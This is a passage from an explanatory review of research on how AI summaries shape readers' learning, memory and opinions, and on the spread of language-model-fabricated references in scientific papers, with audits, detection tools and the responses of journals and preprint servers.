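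People's own ratings can be particularly misleading. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which students who used ChatGPT reported greater mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. It also describes a smaller comparison, similar to Melumad and Yun's, in which people who researched online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, while those who used a search engine seemed to engage with the subject in more depth. Melumad and Yun don't rely only on self-ratings, because their evaluators didn't know how each piece of advice was produced.

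Research on education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which associated language model use with better achievement, often by a moderate to large amount. This doesn't necessarily contradict Melumad and Yun, whose experiments tested only the effect of reading a finished answer instead of putting one together. A student can also use a model to get feedback on an essay or to practise for an exam, which both take effort. Melumad advises using a model freely for quick facts but not relying on its summaries alone for a deep understanding of a subject.

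### Memory and influence

Errors in a text can also change what people remember of something they have already read about. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted both their memory of the incident and their opinions about it. Two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, each gave only partial protection.

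The report described a police incident, not a study, so the result applies only indirectly to summaries of research. The participants had already read an accurate account, which could have helped them notice the errors in the report. Someone who reads a summary of a paper they have never opened has no such account, so they might be even easier to mislead. But a scientist who knows the field may notice that a result is implausible.

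People may not realise how much a summary has affected them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people saw Amazon-style AI summaries and customer reviews of products. Both the summaries and the reviews changed their opinions, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. They said they preferred the customer reviews, but often underestimated how far the summaries had swayed them. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries also changed people's attitudes and support for policies, even though political opinions are harder to shift than opinions about products.

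Citations can add to this influence. In a study cited by Agnoli and colleagues, people trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations. In the health overviews, though, citations made no difference to accuracy.

### Doctors and fabricated abstracts

Specialist knowledge should offer some protection, and a small trial in 2026 tested how much. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports the results, which were published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read and rated four abstracts written by GPT-5, for a total of 80 ratings. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

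| | Would act on it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate abstract | 31 | 9 |
| False abstract | 23 | 17 |

The doctors would have acted on 78% of the accurate abstracts and 58% of the false ones. Yesil concludes that they accepted false abstracts almost as often as accurate ones. That is a bit too strong, since 20 percentage points is not trivial, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. The likelihood ratio, the first percentage divided by the second, was 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.85. The interval includes 1, which would mean that the doctors couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

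Half of the abstracts were false, which is far more than a doctor would normally meet. If a share *f* of abstracts is false, the share of false ones among those that the doctors would act on is

$$\frac{0.575f}{0.575f + 0.775(1-f)}$$

This is 43% with *f* = 0.5 and 3.8% with *f* = 0.05. So if one abstract in 20 were false, the doctors' judgement would reduce the share of false abstracts among those they acted on by only about a quarter. Most would still be accurate, but that is because most abstracts were accurate to begin with.

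Yesil blames the polished writing, and the doctors gave the two kinds of abstract nearly identical scores for structure and grammar. But all 80 ratings were of text by GPT-5, so the trial can't show whether a false abstract by a human would have fooled the doctors less. The doctors also rated the abstracts they chose to act on as more accurate, which is unsurprising because they have good reason to act on claims they believe.

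The doctors were also only saying what they would do. In practice, they might have looked up the study or asked a colleague. Still, the trial suggests that even specialists can't reliably detect a false finding just by reading a summary of it. They would need the study itself or other evidence on the same question.

### Compared with reading nothing

Spitale and Germani's objection applies here too. Without an AI summary, many people would have read only a headline, or nothing. For them, a summary that is right nine times out of ten would be an improvement, even if it teaches them less than a proper search would.

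Pew's figures partly support this. People clicked a result in 15% of searches without a summary, and clicked a result or a cited source in about 9% of searches with one. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they stopped people from opening a page in about six of every 100 searches. In most of the others, people wouldn't have opened a page anyway, so the summary replaced only a glance at the list of results.

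But that glance may have been useful. A list of results shows who published each page and often quotes a line from it, and readers can see when two headlines disagree. People also ended their session more often on pages with a summary (26%) than on pages without one (16%). Some had presumably found what they needed, but others may have stopped before finding something better.

Melumad and Yun's experiments don't settle the matter, because they compared people who read summaries with people who had been asked to search the web. They therefore show what is lost when a summary replaces a search, but not what is gained when it replaces nothing, which the six searches in 100 suggest is much more common. Those six may still matter disproportionately if they include the questions that people cared about enough to read a whole page.

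The answer also depends on how good the summary is. For someone who would otherwise have read nothing, the health overviews did well at the most urgent task. On 413 questions that described a possible emergency, they told people to get care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time. But where doctors had foreseen a particular dangerous mistake, more than a fifth of the overviews made it, giving readers false advice that they would have avoided by reading nothing.

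Ordinary search results can mislead people too. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, studied searches about conspiracy theories and warned that the ranked results were not foolproof. It also found that on one topic, 12.5% of the AI overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A fair comparison would give some people the overview and others only the list of results, let both groups click as they liked, and then ask them factual questions. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment came close to this design, but Xu and colleagues report its results for clicks and satisfaction, not what people knew afterwards.

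## References in published papers to work that does not exist

Some of the references that models invent end up in published papers. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes one case. Early in 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited Cabanac's work. The cited title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, which never published it, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had checked them all, but that this one had slipped in during drafting.

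### Estimating a total

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025 to find out how common references to nonexistent work are. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities), and a 10% random sample of PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal articles).

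The researchers measured how much the share of references that match no known work had grown, because counting all of them would far overstate the number of references to nonexistent work. Databases lack many real works and software often misreads titles, so some references had no match long before ChatGPT.

They first compared each title with the records of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the matching rules, which allow for small differences such as three changed characters. This step matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to sources such as news articles and extracted garbled titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or if at least three records mentioned it.

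Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the rise in the unmatched share between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and month *t*, adjusted for changes in which journals and conferences people cite. If papers from that month contain $R_t$ references, the estimated number of fabricated ones is

$$N_t = R_t \cdot \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose that 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% have none now. In a month with 100,000 references, 1,400 have no match, which is 400 more than expected. The method can't identify which 400 these are, so it gives each unmatched reference the same probability of being fabricated, 400/1,400, or about 29%. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, by counting deaths above the usual number without determining which people the heat killed.

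The table gives the results for August 2025. The last two columns show how much the share of papers with unmatched references grew over the study period, in percentage points.

| Collection | Fabricated references | Estimated number that month | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | +3.6 | +0.10 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | +1.5 | +0.17 |
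| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | +1.4 | +0.02 |

SSRN's rate is the highest but may also be the least reliable. If 767 fabricated references were 1.91% of the total, there were only about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average, so the papers behind the figure may not be typical.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for all of 2025. The figure is less precise than it looks, because they projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve. If the projection covers September to December, and each of those months had at least as many fabricated references as August, more than a third of the total is extrapolated.

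The researchers call the estimate conservative. They counted only references whose titles don't exist, so they missed references with real titles but invented authors. They also left out the 18.2% of references that had no title.

### How the references are spread

The last two columns of the table suggest that the invented references in these totals are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. Papers with a small share of unmatched references became much more common, while papers with mostly unmatched ones remained rare outside SSRN. Zhao and colleagues think authors accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them all.

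The fabricated references may still be concentrated in fewer papers than this suggests. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. But the share of papers with a few unmatched references grew by only 1.4 percentage points. Unless the two figures cover different periods, many of the affected papers must contain several fabricated references.

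### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Papers with fabricated references tend to come from small teams and less experienced researchers. Before 2023, their last authors had published an estimated 62% fewer papers on arXiv than the last authors of other papers from the same field and month. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central.

By 2025, this gap in output had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help inexperienced or careless researchers write more papers. But early-career researchers usually publish more over time, and the comparison didn't match authors by career stage, so part of the change would probably have happened anyway.

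The names in a fabricated reference are often invented too. When the names matched real researchers on arXiv, those researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the people named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

Real references in the same papers also favoured prominent scholars, which fits the preference for highly cited work that Algaba and colleagues found in GPT-4o. This preference may affect who gets scientific credit more than the fabricated references do. If a model invents a fifth of its references and an author copies them all, the paper gains four real references chosen by the model for every invented one.

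### What moderators and journals miss

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, though they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references got through, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

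Journals seem to remove few fabricated references before publication. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Fabrication was less common in the most influential tenth of journals and more common in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

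The 85.3% figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it doesn't mean that journals miss 85% of the fabricated references they receive. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI, a company that checks references for publishers, flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. An editor of a political economy journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

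### Checking suspicious references by hand

In the second part of *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues checked individual references instead of estimating a total. They ran CiteVerifier on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. The program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for the flagged works.

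Of the 2,530 references, 1,301 were real and another 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of all the papers. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

Some of these references did not come from AI. One security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT, cites a conference paper that was never in the proceedings. Another 136 of the invalid references are real works with the wrong details. The most common of these gives the wrong subtitle for the paper "AugMix" and appears in 16 papers. The researchers traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review.

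Other conference audits also found a rise in fabricated references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, identified nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 fabricated references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

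*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, is the largest audit to identify individual references. It covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

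In their *Lancet* audit, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Much of the difference probably comes from the audit's stricter test. As Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, the audit counted a reference only if its DOI or PubMed number didn't match the details given and its title was missing from the main databases. It couldn't count a fabricated reference that had neither number. According to *Practical Neurology*, the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

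*Nature* and Grounded AI got a figure closer to that of Zhao and colleagues. Grounded AI's software ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. That is about one in 62 of the 4,000 publications, and the share would probably have been higher if the journalists had checked more. So the *Lancet* figures are better evidence of the trend than of the total.

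### Copying without checking

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, mostly to learn why these references go unnoticed, and got 94 usable replies. Of the respondents, 39 (41.5%) admitted copying BibTeX entries (references in a standard computer format) without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly.

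The respondents were volunteers from a few branches of computer science, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Copying a BibTeX entry is fairly safe if it comes from the publisher but much less safe if it comes from a chatbot. The answers may make researchers look more careful than they are, since 86.7% also claimed to verify their references.

Checking references once may not be enough. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz checked all the references, but the journal's editor found a fake one that the chatbot had added.

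### Whether language models caused the rise

The audits can't establish the cause of any single fabricated reference. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Paper mills may use language models too, so these explanations overlap.

The way Zhao and colleagues matched references could also produce part of the rise they found. An obscure report from 2019 has had years to collect the three mentions on Google Scholar that would make it count as real, but a report from 2025 has not. The unmatched share would go up in the latest months even if nobody made up references. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding references to journals and other venues that hardly appeared before 2023.

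Fabricated references were more common in papers with abstracts that detection software flagged as machine-written, and in the arXiv subfields where such writing was most common (a correlation of 0.44). Incomplete databases don't easily explain this link with AI writing. Together with the hand-checked audits, it makes language models the most likely main cause.

It's less clear why the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Topaz notes that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, but that delay would put the rise in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools with web search may have led more people to let AI find their references, but Tay, a librarian in Singapore, attributes almost all fabricated references to chatbots that don't search. Neither claim has direct evidence, because the audits don't record which tools the authors used. More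 people may simply have started asking chatbots for references.

References to work that does not exist can also appear when authors use a model only to format their citations. In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary because most of its dozen or so references didn't appear in public databases. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to format as references and hadn't checked the result. They had apparently started with real papers, but readers could no longer tell which ones.

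Fabricated references are still rare. In August 2025 they made up about one in 260 references on arXiv and one in 370 in PubMed Central, whereas about one in six citations in medical papers misreports a real source. In tests, models invent references far more often than fabricated ones appear in papers, so most authors must be finding their references in other ways or removing the false ones.

### Search results and training data

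When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar can't find, Google Scholar may still create an entry for it, marked "[CITATION]". Someone who later looks up a fabricated reference may find this entry and take it as proof that the work exists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes a non-existent work cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Zhao and colleagues found that references with a Google Scholar entry of this kind but no real publication have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. Fabricated references are therefore reaching Google Scholar, but this doesn't show how often people copy them from there, since an entry can come from a single paper. In the *GhostCite* survey, 72.6% of respondents said they usually get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, so copying fabricated references is a real risk.

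AI search tools could also spread fabricated references, since a tool that retrieves only real papers can still repeat one that appears in those papers. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn today's fabricated references, because developers train on the same open collections. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on arXiv papers and academic PDFs. But neither Zhao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested any model for this. Most fabricated references would probably have little effect, since a model rarely memorizes something that appears only once in its training data, and invented titles vary from one answer to the next. A model is more likely to learn a false title that many papers repeat, such as a wrong title for "AugMix" that has 220 citations on Google Scholar. Researchers could test this by checking whether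 new models produce false titles that first appeared in papers published before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

### Automatic detection

Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or had other problems, such as the wrong authors.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
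| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter a lot when most references are real. If 39 of every 10,000 references (0.39%) were fabricated and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would flag about 38 of the fabricated references and about 5,000 real ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

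The three test documents may have been unusually difficult. CiteVerifier did much better on conference papers, where 29% of the references it flagged were invalid. But it compares only titles, and the researchers had filtered out text-extraction errors before counting the flags. A journal could reasonably use such a tool to choose which references an editor should look up, but not to reject papers automatically.

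### Responses in 2026

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, including fabricated references. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces existing policy. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. After the ban, it may require an author's next few submissions, typically three, to pass peer review first.

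Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv must also meet a high standard of proof, which is easy when a paper has ten invented references but harder when it has only one, because the author could plausibly blame a copying mistake.

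Conferences have started to check references. For ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a fabricated reference, but wouldn't say how many papers that was. At ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, checks of the final versions found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

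Publishers vary in strictness. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with fabricated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may let authors revise them if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* that the journal will reject a paper for this even after provisionally accepting it.

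The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* has one of the strictest policies on fabricated references. According to 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, the journal will retract published papers that contain them and ban all their authors for three to five years, or permanently. The journal also counts it as fabrication to deliberately cite a real work for something it doesn't say, or to pad a reference list with works the authors haven't read.

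When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, 98.4% of the papers that cited nonexistent work had not been corrected or retracted. Editors can also cite work that does not exist. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating an editorial on academic freedom, written by two of its own journal editors, that contains several fake references.

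In the two largest audits, the rate of hallucinated references was still rising when the data ended. Zhao and colleagues' data for arXiv and bioRxiv end in August 2025, and Topaz and colleagues' data end in February 2026. Both are too old to confirm a November 2026 headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), which suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Models with working search tools invent fewer references, but papers written with older models will keep appearing for some time.
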